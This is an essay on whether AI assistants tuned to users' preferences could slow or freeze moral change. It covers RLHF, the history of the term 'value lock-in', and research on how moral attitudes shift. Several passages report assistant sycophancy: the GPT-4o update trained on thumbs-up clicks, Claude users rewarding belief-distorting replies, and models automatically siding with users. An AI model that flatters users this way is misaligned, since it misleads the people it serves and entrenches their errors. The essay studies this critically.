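# Could AI That Serves Current Preferences Freeze Moral Attitudes?

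## What does it mean for AI to freeze moral attitudes?

Moral attitudes are people's views about whether acts or practices are right, wrong or permissible. They change over time. Britain, for example, once ran a slave trade that almost nobody there would now defend. Since about 2021, some researchers and philosophers have worried that artificial intelligence could slow or stop such changes, because developers build assistants such as ChatGPT largely to give people the answers they now prefer. A freeze is a marked fall in how fast moral attitudes change, or in how readily they change in response to new reasons or conditions. A delay, in which attitudes end up in the same place some years late, is a weaker effect.

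Suppose a Bristol merchant in 1750 could ask an AI assistant whether it is wrong to invest in a slaving voyage. The company that built the assistant has paid several hundred of his contemporaries to compare its answers, and most of them marked down any answer that dwelt on the captives. So the assistant gives him an estimate of his return, a note on insurance and the assurance that respectable men do this all the time. It doesn't mention that a few Quakers already condemn slavery in print. Nobody has forced a view on him, and he probably rates the answer highly.

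Researchers have built parts of this scenario. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models further on historical text, one set for each century from the 13th to the 21st. People from past centuries can't be surveyed, so one model stands in for the people of a century and a second model learns from its replies. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a model whose knowledge stops at the end of 1930 and whose developers used Victorian etiquette guides in place of modern chat data.

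### How preference tuning works

The merchant's assistant is a preference-satisfying assistant, meaning its makers train and judge it by how well its answers match what users or raters say or show they prefer. This training is called preference tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to produce text from a huge body of writing, and it has four steps.

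1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers gather many thousands of these choices from many people.

2. **Fit a reward model.** This is a second model that takes an answer and returns a single score, r. Developers usually adjust it until the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B comes out as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. If 80 of 100 raters in Bristol prefer the answer that excuses the voyage, the best fit puts that answer about 1.39 points ahead.

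3. **Adjust the language model.** The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty, with a weight they choose, for drifting away from the original model. The weight matters a lot. Say the two answers started out equally likely. With a weight of 1, the ideal result of training is a model that excuses the voyage 80 times in 100, just as the raters did. With a weight of 0.1 it gives the other answer about once in a million.

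4. **Repeat with new user data.** After release, people's ratings and choices feed the next round. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a real example: by then the company had released five major updates to its GPT-4o model within a year, and the April 2025 one added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Real systems are more complicated than this. OpenAI also rewards answers for being correct, safe and in line with its own written rules, so user preference is one signal among several. Some developers also skip the fourth step. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of preferences about who should get a donated kidney, notes that the standard way to build a morally aligned system is to ask people for their moral preferences once. The study found that the resulting models made more errors over time for participants whose preferences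 were unstable.

An assistant that never gets new data becomes outdated. If it does get new data, it learns partly from itself, because the people it learns from have been reading its answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that even an assistant that keeps up with changing values tends to reinforce the status quo if it merely follows them.

### Instructions, preferences and considered values

An assistant could serve the merchant's instructions, his stated preferences, or his considered values. If he tells it to work out his share of the cargo, following his instruction means doing the sum. His stated preferences cover how he likes to be answered, and he shows them by choosing one reply over another. His considered values are those he would hold after learning the facts and weighing the reasons, for example after a ship's surgeon had described the hold to him, though he may never reach that point.

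Preference tuning records people's stated preferences about answers, so a rater who picks an answer excusing the trade may approve of the trade or may just like the prose. People also adjust what they want to what they are used to, and someone who has always had little may ask for little. Considered values would avoid some of these problems, but nobody can observe them. A developer who aims at them has to guess which facts the merchant should hear and how long he should think, and the developer's own morals will shape that guess.

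Error theory, a position in metaethics (the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are), makes actual preferences look like the natural target for AI. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended it in the 1970s. It holds that moral claims try to state facts but that there are no such facts, so all of them are untrue. On this view, "the slave trade is wrong" is untrue in the same way as "that woman is a witch". If error theory is right, the merchant's assistant can't get the moral facts wrong, because there are none, but people still have preferences that a company can count.

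Getting from there to "so give them what they want" takes another premise. "Assistants ought to satisfy preferences" would itself be untrue if it were a moral claim, so an error theorist has to offer it as a practical policy, perhaps because customers will pay for it or because it avoids fights over whose morals to install. Error theory also leaves considered values on the table, since there may well be a fact about what the merchant would want after reflection. (Whether a freeze would be any loss if there are no moral facts is a further question.)

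### Where the term "value lock-in" comes from

In AI research, the worry was first about training text, not users' preferences. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned of "value-lock", in which technology that relies on language models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". They reasoned that social movements change norms partly by changing language, while a model's training text reflects the time when it was collected. For example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write up earlier cases. Bender and colleagues thought that retraining large models often enough to keep up with such shifts would cost too much, and that movements with little media attention might never enter the data at all.

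Later that year, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) used the phrase "value lock-in" for much the same problem. One of its examples is "queer", a slur that its targets reclaimed. A model that still reflects earlier values could make such reclaiming harder.

Longtermists, who think influencing the very distant future is a moral priority, used the same phrase for something much bigger. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines lock-in as a state in which the values determining the long-term future "can no longer be altered", and its reading list includes notes on the subject that the physicist Jess Riedel published in July 2021. The philosopher William MacAskill gave the idea a chapter in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In a passage quoted in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he likens the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when rival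 philosophies competed, and suggests that technology could end this diversity.

MacAskill pictures people in power using artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to pursue their goals indefinitely, since software can copy itself and doesn't age. This is very different from a chatbot that pleases its users. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objected that the book mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and imposes its values. In the other, nobody takes over, and competition between cultures gradually makes the fittest values the most common.

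Qiu and colleagues tied the term to preference tuning in the ProgressGym paper. They argued that RLHF can't prevent lock-in because the raters bring the moral blind spots of their own time. In a follow-up, *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) attributed lock-in to the loop in the fourth step above, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and learn them again. They defined lock-in as one set of ideas, values or beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink to the margins or vanish. This is close to the current general sense, in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

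MacAskill has become less keen on the term "lock-in". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that it suggests a state nobody can escape, and so leaves out societies whose rulers could change course but never do.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

As this history would suggest, people who talk about AI freezing morality often mean different things. The phrase has at least four meanings, which need to be measured differently.

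The simplest meaning is that moral attitudes change more slowly. To detect this, researchers would ask representative samples the same question in the same words each year, such as whether it is wrong to keep hens in cages, and measure how many percentage points the answers move. They would then compare the years before and after assistants became common, and compare heavy users with similar people who don't use assistants. The overall share can stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions, so researchers would also need to survey the same individuals repeatedly. Some of the movement in those individuals' answers will be inconsistent answering rather than changed attitudes, which is the problem in the title of *Moral Change or Noise?*. Change also slows by itself near unanimity, because a view that 97% of people hold can gain only three more points.

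Less variety is a separate matter, concerning how widely views are spread at one moment. A common measure is entropy, which is highest when people divide evenly among the options. An even split between two views has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47. Qiu and colleagues measure lock-in by loss of diversity. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT, they found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions came out, though in some cases variety rose over time. Concepts in chat messages are only a rough proxy for moral attitudes. A deeper problem is that fast moral change can also reduce variety. A country that goes from an even split over slavery to near-unanimity against it loses most of its variety on the subject through the kind of change that a freeze would prevent.

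Freezing could also mean that people respond less to new reasons. The right way to measure this is an experiment in which researchers give a randomly chosen half of a group an argument or fact that is new to them, give the other half nothing, and see how much further the first half's attitudes move. They would run it on heavy users of AI assistants and on other people, and repeat it over the years. The reasons have to be new to everyone, because people who have already taken an argument into account won't move much when they hear it again, even if they are open to persuasion. Slow change in attitudes doesn't necessarily show a weaker response to reasons, since a population might be entirely open to persuasion and still hold the same views for a decade because nothing new has come up.

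Irreversibility is the hardest to measure because it is a claim about the future. *What is lock-in?*, from a group called Formation Research, offers a workable test, which counts a feature of the world as locked in if it stays constant, within stated error bounds, from one time to a much later one. The Great Wall of China meets this test. But the test can't be applied until the later time arrives, and something can last for centuries without being hard to change.

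MacAskill quotes a definition of global value lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman that instead concerns the values powerful actors could hold in the future. Before the lock-in, these actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will leave it. Measuring lock-in in this sense would mean tracking how far informed forecasts narrow. For ordinary assistants, a simpler check is to withdraw or retune the assistant for some users and see whether their attitudes start to change again.

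Moral attitudes freeze when they change more slowly, become less responsive, or both. A loss of variety may contribute to a freeze, and an irreversible freeze would amount to value lock-in.

Polarization doesn't count as a freeze, at least while it is going on, because attitudes are still moving, sometimes quickly, as people sort into camps that drift apart. Qiu and colleagues also link polarization to recommender systems rather than language models. Recommender systems choose content for each user separately, and some researchers blame these personal feeds for polarization, although systematic reviews haven't settled the question. Language models mostly learn from all users together, which Qiu and colleagues think would draw a population toward one shared position. In their view, personalizing the assistants wouldn't solve the problem, because it would replace one large echo chamber with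 a small one for each user.

A polarized population can also freeze once its camps have formed. People stop switching sides or responding to the other camp's arguments, but opinions remain as widely spread as before, so a researcher who looked only for a loss of variety would miss the freeze.

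## How do moral attitudes change without AI?

Any grandchildren of the Bristol merchant of 1750 probably lived to see Parliament abolish the British slave trade in 1807. Such changes have several causes, which work at very different speeds. People campaign against a practice, and those who suffer under it resist. Small groups hold to their view until larger ones give way. People who kept their views to themselves find out that their neighbours share them. Old people die, and young people with different views take their place.

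### Campaigners and the people they speak for

The sociologist Howard Becker used the term "moral entrepreneur" in his book *Outsiders* (1963) for a person or group that campaigns to change what others regard as right or wrong. Becker thought that a rule against some behaviour exists only because somebody pushed for it. His examples include the Prohibitionists, who wanted to ban alcohol in the United States, and Anthony Comstock, who campaigned against obscene material in the 19th century. Such campaigners often believe they are helping people of lower social status. If they win, they need professionals to draft the rule and officials to enforce it. Becker counted these officials as moral entrepreneurs too. Because they then have jobs to protect, a successful campaign can make the next change harder. A successful campaign can also be a mistake, as with national Prohibition, which was repealed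 after 13 years.

The people affected play little part in Becker's account. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes them central to hers, and her main case is slavery. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, an account of one of her lectures, describes her example of John Newton, the slave trader who later became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious while he worked in the trade but had no scruples about it. He came to regard it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

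Anderson argues that power distorts moral thinking. People who profit from a practice find it easy to believe that it's right, and they don't have to listen to the people it harms. They can rebut or ignore an argument, but petitions, boycotts, strikes and revolts are harder to ignore because they impose losses on the powerful and show that the people they have discounted make claims of their own.

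British abolition involved plenty of this contention. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how, within a few years, local chapters flooded Parliament with petitions and people across religious and social divides boycotted slave-grown sugar, the most profitable plantation crop. A conservative backlash to the French Revolution stalled the movement, but it recovered because activists persisted and enslaved people resisted. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, within two years of a large uprising by enslaved people in Jamaica.

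Abolishing slavery didn't settle what should replace it. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats the aftermath in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as a set of "experiments in living", meaning attempts to test a moral principle by living under it. Many planters thought freedom meant the same work for wages, while many freed people wanted land of their own. By fighting over the terms, freed people changed what others understood freedom to be. Anderson concludes more generally that a society is more likely to correct its moral biases when everyone affected can help run and interpret the experiment.

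It's unclear how far the case supports her, because argument and contention are hard to separate in it. The pamphlets and sermons were arguments, and most of the people who signed petitions or gave up sugar were Britons whom slavery didn't harm. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces the campaign's start in the late 1780s to conditions created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Some economists credit industrialization more, because it gave influence to people with little stake in the old order. Neither explanation suggests that argument would have been enough, and critics of slavery had been publishing for more than a century before Parliament acted. Still, the abolition of slavery is a single case, or a few related ones, and other moral changes may have needed less contention.

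### Epistemic friction

Newton's clear conscience is an example of what the philosopher José Medina calls active ignorance, which people keep up because it suits them. Epistemic friction, his term for the resistance that one group's beliefs meet from another's, disturbs this ignorance. Beneficial friction makes people compare their view with a rival one, notice what they have missed and answer for what they think. Friction can also do harm, for example when hecklers silence a speaker. Moral friction is a broader term for any disagreement, criticism or discomfort that makes a person reconsider a moral attitude.

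Medina (2011), in *Toward a Foucaultian Epistemology of Resistance*, finds one source of friction in what the French philosopher Michel Foucault called counter-memory, meaning the things that some people still remember but official history leaves out. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, gave British readers such a memory when he published his life story in 1789. Medina doesn't want the official account and its rivals to merge into one agreed version, because he thinks the good comes from the contest between them.

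*Injustices that Colonize the Mind, Linguistic Activism and Epistemic Decolonization* (2026) examines how people come to notice an injustice. Its model is consciousness-raising, the practice in grassroots movements of helping people become aware of injustices. It argues that coining and promoting new labels is not enough. People also need counter-narratives, which let them use a new concept against the accepted story. For example, American feminists spread the phrase "sexual harassment" in the 1970s. The label became effective once women told similar stories in public and described as an abuse of power what their bosses had called flirting.

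Medina's account is philosophical and doesn't measure how much friction changes minds. Friction can also backfire. Christopher Bail and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who encountered opposing views could become more extreme in their own. The effect of friction probably depends a great deal on who supplies it and how.

### Minorities that don't give in

Social psychologists have studied one kind of friction in the laboratory, called minority influence, in which a consistent minority changes the views of a majority. The classic experiment, reported in *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority* (Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, 1969), used 172 participants in groups of six. Each experimental group had four real participants and two confederates, who worked for the researchers. Everyone had to name the colour of 36 blue slides.

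When the two confederates called every slide green, the real participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time, or about three slides each. When the confederates said "green" for 24 slides and "blue" for 12, the figure was 1.25%. A colour discrimination test suggested that participants' perception had shifted as well as their answers. Moscovici and his co-workers concluded that consistency is what makes a minority influential. According to Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, an effective minority should also seem confident and unbiased, and it shouldn't back down under hostility.

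In a follow-up, Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) looked for private change more directly. After each slide, participants also named the colour of the afterimage they saw on a white screen. They were told that the confederate belonged either to a majority or to a minority. As the researchers had predicted, the minority changed what people reported seeing, and more so once the confederate had left. They got the same result when they repeated the study. Other researchers' results were less supportive. Doms and Van Avermaet, for instance, found that a majority shifted the afterimages too, which undercuts the idea that minorities have a special power over private judgement.

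Even the 1969 effect is small, since participants still said "blue" more than nine times in ten. They also risked nothing by saying "green".

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues (2018) added financial stakes. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. If the names matched, both earned money, and if not, both lost some. They never saw what the rest of the group was doing. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who always typed a different name.

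In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the population, and by the final round only 6% of the others, on average, were using the new name. In the other five, they made up 25% to 31%, and a majority adopted the new name in each group. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

The researchers' model explains why a quarter can be enough. A player remembers roughly the last dozen rounds and types the name that seems most likely to match. Suppose everyone except the confederates still uses the old name. If confederates are 15% of the group, the chance that the new name came up in more than half of a player's last 12 rounds is about 1 in 1,500. If they are 25%, it's about 1 in 70. Each player who switches makes others more likely to switch. In the model, the tipping point for very large populations is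 24.3%.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure. Earlier theories and case studies had suggested anything from 10% to 40%, and in their own model the number rises if people have longer memories. Change was also easier in the experiment than it is in moral reform. Players met at random, so everyone kept running into the dissenters, whereas real dissenters often talk mostly to each other. Players also didn't care which name won, while a slave owner had his income and his good opinion of himself at stake. When the researchers simulated people with a bias toward the established convention, the necessary minority grew only slightly, but that bias was much weaker than a moral conviction.

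This mechanism can serve bad causes as well as good ones. The same paper cites China, where the government has paid people to steer online discussion toward national pride and away from grievances.

### Thresholds and hidden opinions

Two populations with almost the same opinions can end up acting very differently. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) illustrates this with a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before he does. Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

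If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when r no longer changes. The rule suits any yes-or-no choice that gets easier as others make it, including saying in public that a common practice is wrong. As Granovetter stressed, it also means that nobody can infer people's private views from their collective behavior.

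Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. People don't follow their thresholds exactly, and someone who is angry or drunk may speak up early. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a little randomness to the model. In one of their settings, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees only one other participant still joins with a probability of about 45%, so participation can still spread when nobody has a threshold of 1. They also simulated groups of 100 with thresholds averaging 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached almost full participation and the rest stalled. With the randomness, every group reached full participation. But the outcome stayed hard to predict in groups of ten, so whether dissent spreads within a small circle may still depend on exactly who is in it.

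The economist Timur Kuran adds that people often express a preference in public that differs from their private one, which he calls preference falsification. In *Now out of Never*, an article about the East European revolutions of 1989, he argued that people who despised their governments had kept quiet, which made the regimes look stronger and misled everyone, themselves included, about the chance of a successful uprising. Once enough people lost their fear, open opposition could grow explosively.

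Kuran gave another example in a conversation with Yascha Mounk for the magazine Persuasion. Weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. Kuran also said that people don't like falsifying their preferences, because they give something up by doing it. That's one reason hidden dissent can come out quickly when it becomes safer to speak.

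Researchers can check for hidden discontent before a revolution, which helps answer the objection that anyone can claim afterwards that it was there all along. In a list experiment, they give half of a sample three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has had to admit it. If only 10% admit it when an interviewer asks directly, many are hiding their view. Ordinary surveys and ratings capture only people's public views, so an assistant that learns from what people are willing to say would learn those views too.

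### Changed minds and new people

A population's attitudes can also shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that over about twelve years a fifth of a country's adults die and young people reaching adulthood replace them. If 30% of those who died accepted same-sex marriage and 70% of the new adults do, overall support rises by 0.2 × 40, or 8 percentage points. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, a cohort being people born around the same time. If support rose by 20 points, the other 12 must have come from people who were adults throughout and changed their minds.

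Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose too fast for generational replacement alone to explain it. In Gallup's polls it went from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015. About 30% of adults turned over in those 19 years, so to produce a 33-point rise the new adults would have had to be 110 points more favourable than the people they replaced, which is impossible. Many people must have changed their minds. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, a panel study by Lee and Mutz, followed people from 2008 to 2016 to test three possible reasons: more contact with people they knew to be gay or lesbian, declining religiosity and rising education.

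According to *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017), most American attitudes are fairly stable, and the shift on same-sex marriage was unusual compared with typical rates of change. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 survey items, from gun ownership to views on race. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, had asked the same adults these questions three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014.

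The method separates lasting changes from temporary ones. For example, 2,259 people said in three interviews whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 changed their answer. If these changes were all slips or passing moods, about half of those people (129) should have given the new answer again in the third. 147 did, which is evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

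Most items looked like this one. On 75 of them there was no sign of lasting change, and no more than 5% of people changed for good on any of them. Lasting change, where it occurred, tended to involve things people do, such as going to church or to bars, or issues at the centre of public attention. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Support for legalizing marijuana also rose a lot in those years, but mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones.

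A second paper, Vaisey and Kiley's *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), used a different statistical model on 536 sets of answers. In 71% of the sets, fixed dispositions with temporary variation fitted the answers better than lasting change did. Lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Events that produce lasting change seem to be rare and mostly large and public.

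This evidence has limits. Careless answers look like temporary changes of opinion, so they can hide some real change. The 2020 method would also miss a shift in which everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, though the later models allowed for that, and most items were consistent with no overall movement in four years. Four years is also a short period. If 1% of people change permanently every two years, that adds up to 10% in twenty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) found strong support for persistent change within people as they move through life, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

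### Where a freeze would have to act

For most moral attitudes, then, keeping adults from changing their minds wouldn't slow change much, because few of them would have changed their minds anyway. A freeze would have to affect young people. On several items, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change only among people aged 30 or under, and most people seemed to have settled views on gender, family and race by 18. If the influences that shape those views made new cohorts more like the ones they replace, cohort replacement would still change attitudes, but more slowly. In the example above, narrowing the gap from 40 points to 10 would cut the rise over twelve years from 8 points to 2.

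A freeze in moral attitudes would take years to detect. Researchers who followed a panel of adults would notice nothing unusual, because the adults' attitudes would stay steady with or without a freeze. They would have to compare cohorts at the same age, such as 20-year-olds in 2025 and in 2040, and by the time they detected the freeze, fifteen years of young adults would already have grown up with it.

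Adults do change their minds on issues like same-sex marriage. Leading politicians came out in favour between 2006 and 2014, and Kiley and Vaisey think that this shift, together with the prominence of the issue, made more people than usual willing to reconsider. To stop a change of that kind, something would have to keep the issue from becoming prominent, for instance by isolating the few people with low thresholds or by keeping a committed minority below its tipping point, but it wouldn't have to persuade the majority of anything. Private opinion might keep shifting in the meantime, and the result could then be a delay followed by a sudden change, as in 1989.

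## Why might machines that reflect current morals hold them in place?

Companies could unintentionally slow moral change by selling machines that give people the moral answers they expect. The psychologist Ben Kenward and the philosopher Thomas Sinclair made the fullest early case for this in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (2021), written before ChatGPT existed.

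The argument concerns "moral machines", which compute with some representation of moral values in order to act or to advise people. A self-driving car that must choose between hitting three adults and hitting two children is one, but a fire alarm isn't, even though people approve of what it does. Chatbots fit the definition less neatly, since nobody writes a list of values into the reward models used to train them. But these models come close, because they score answers about right and wrong by what raters favour.

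### The argument step by step

1. People trust machines whose judgements match their own. Research on trust in automation suggests that people mostly want a system to keep producing the decisions they expect, and a few studies had found the same for moral decisions.

2. Companies that want customers therefore build prevailing norms into their machines. Principles that nearly everyone shares, such as human rights, don't settle enough cases. They don't tell a car whether to protect its passenger or a pedestrian, for example, so designers fall back on what their users already think.

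3. People hand moral decisions over to the machines, which saves them effort and worry. They already do this with human experts. Some non-religious Jews, for instance, ask rabbis to decide medical dilemmas for them. Once a system has seemed right many times, people become less willing and less able to question it.

4. Reformers then influence people less. Moral progress has come from minorities who won over majorities by argument, by example and by sacrificing themselves, and none of this affects a decision that someone has left to a machine.

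Kenward and Sinclair say it's enough for their conclusion that a machine sometimes influences people when a progressive human might have done so instead. That doesn't seem to be enough, because the machine also displaces people with conventional views and people with worse ones. Suppose a woman has 100 conversations about moral questions in a year, five of them with reformers, and an assistant replaces 20 of the 100 at random. About four of the 100 would still be with reformers. The drop from 5% to 4% would slow moral change somewhat but wouldn't stop it.

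The loss could matter more near a tipping point. In the naming game run by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority of about 25% could convert a group. If a fifth of everyone's encounters were with a machine that always used the old name, the minority would have to be about 31% of the people to be heard as often as 25% would be without the machine. The loss would also be bigger if people asked the machine the very questions their friends would have argued with them about.

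### Frozen accidents and easy consciences

Legal rules can outlast the conditions they suited. The legal scholar Simon Deakin uses the term "frozen accidents" for rules in English employment law that once suited masters and servants but no longer suit employers and employees. They survive partly because later laws build on them, so changing one means changing many, and partly because people tend to find justifications for whatever already exists. Kenward and Sinclair expect moral machines to preserve norms in the same way, since these machines, like the law, are supposed to give reliable and objective verdicts on how to behave.

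The comparison probably holds less well for chatbots, since a company can retrain a model in weeks, as OpenAI's repeated updates to GPT-4o show. If moral norms get stuck in AI, they will probably persist in things that carry over from one model to the next, such as training data or the software other firms have built around a model's verdicts.

The other mechanism relies on the gap between what people profess and what they do. Professed values tend to be more progressive because they are easy to state, while behaviour depends more on values that people have absorbed without thinking about them. Acting against one's stated values is uncomfortable. A man who says he cares about animals might ask a machine whether his usual factory-farmed chicken is all right. If the machine's makers based its advice on how people normally behave, it will tell him that it is and relieve his discomfort.

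Kenward and Sinclair compare this to moral licensing, in which a small good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse elsewhere, sometimes enough to outweigh the good. The evidence for licensing is mixed. Irene Blanken and colleagues reported three failed attempts to replicate well-known licensing results in 2014, but their later review of the field found a modest average effect.

### What they count as moral progress

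Kenward and Sinclair need some idea of what moral progress is to argue that machines would impede it. But if they could name the correct moral values, engineers could program those values into the machines and the problem would go away. So they offer only a Minimal Principle of Moral Progress. Under this principle, a morality makes progress if a shift in its values changes how people behave and makes "catastrophic, large-scale suffering" much less likely, without a matching rise in human rights violations.

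The principle gives a sufficient condition for progress, but other changes can count as progress too. A shift in values that made nuclear war much less likely would meet the condition. Acceptance of same-sex marriage may well be progress too, but the principle doesn't settle it. The principle also doesn't identify one set of values for engineers to use, because many different moralities would lower the risk of catastrophe.

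A machine that holds norms in place would also keep them from getting worse. Kenward and Sinclair don't weigh this benefit. Their argument is strongest where current norms are already leading to disaster.

They think this is true of the environment. They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2018 estimate that even a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C required cutting carbon emissions by about half within roughly a decade. People are slow to see such a problem as a moral one because the harm is distant and nobody intends it. Most Europeans claim to care about the environment as much as they care about other people, but they don't act like it, and many feel they have done enough once they have done something. A machine that was sold as environmentally ethical but followed ordinary behaviour would reassure them further. On this account, people change their habits when they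 see prominent members of their own group live differently, which a machine can't show them.

### Why not give the machines better values?

An engineer might respond by programming a machine with more progressive values than its users have. Kenward and Sinclair's first objection is that she would have no right to do so. She could claim a sort of democratic backing for copying prevailing norms, but choosing one progressive morality out of many would impose her own outlook or that of a small group. This is a serious objection, though the democratic backing is weak where a norm's victims had no say in it, as with the Bristol merchant's assistant, which learned from several hundred of his contemporaries, none of them captives.

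They also doubt that it would work. People tend to disparage anyone who seems morally better than they are, which protects their own self-image. Psychologists call this do-gooder derogation. It's more likely when people want to do what they are being warned against, when the adviser seems to be deliberately presenting itself as morally superior, and when the adviser seems hypocritical. A chatbot that recommends a vegan diet could easily meet all three conditions, partly because it doesn't eat.

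Outgroup derogation, the tendency to discount the opinions of people seen as belonging to a different group, adds to the problem. Sometimes an argument from a distrusted group strengthens the view it was meant to change. A machine is about as different from the people it advises as an adviser can be. Kenward and Sinclair predicted that machines would be poor moral persuaders because of this bias and because machines can only offer reasons, which the pair rank among the least effective ways to change behaviour.

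In a 2023 peer review, *Review of: "Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support"*, Kenward wrote that designers of moral advisers face a dilemma, because advice well ahead of common norms would provoke hostility and advice in line with them would achieve nothing. His example was that most people understand that vegans cause lower emissions, but many still hate being told to be more like them.

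Kenward and Sinclair knew of no research that tested these reactions on moral machines, and they conceded that they had little direct data for their argument as a whole. Later work supports their claim about trust. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, with more than 2,600 participants, which found that people trusted human advisers more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. This distrust may fade with use. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that most people wouldn't choose a computer for ethical advice, but that a Wharton study found their attitudes changed once they saw how good it could be.

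So far, machines seem able to change people's moral judgements. ChatGPT's advice shifted views on sacrificing one life to save five, both in the study of 767 Americans covered in Vox's *Please don't turn to ChatGPT for moral advice. Yet* and in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). This makes a progressive machine look more workable, but it also makes a conventional one look more dangerous, because people would be more likely to follow that one too. However, participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, and do-gooder derogation, the tendency to put down people who act more morally than oneself, is supposed to be strongest when people do have something to lose.

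### Do people prefer advisers who agree with them?

The best test of the first step so far is an experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. For someone who put family first, one adviser said to keep the family time because being there matters. Another gave the same advice, but because turning down this job would leave them free for a bigger offer. The third said to take the promotion because the money would help them care for their family.

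Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite decision. It got 40% of the choices, about 8 points more than the adviser that matched them on both and 10 more than the one that matched only their decision. So people don't simply want a machine that reaches the same decision they did. When participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, their preference shifted toward the one that matched both, though there was no clear favorite.

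This only partly undermines the first step. The popular adviser still argued from the participant's own values, and no adviser in the study rejected both the values and the decision, as a reformer might. The dilemmas were also personal choices on which reasonable people differ, and someone who welcomes a second opinion about a promotion may not welcome being told that their business is monstrous.

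People may say they want an adviser who challenges them and still reward one who complies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Users who chose to submit feedback gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or making value judgements for them.

### Whose morals do companies build in?

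The second step describes preference tuning fairly well, considering that it predates the spread of chatbots. But companies now also train models on principles they write themselves, sometimes against what users would like to hear. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that the company trained newer models not to side with users automatically in relationship disputes, using a second copy of Claude to grade the answers against Anthropic's written constitution. Claude Opus 4.7 took the user's side automatically about half as often as the version before it, though Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training. A company can evidently resist its users' preferences, but it then needs some other authority for its choices, which brings back the objection about legitimacy.

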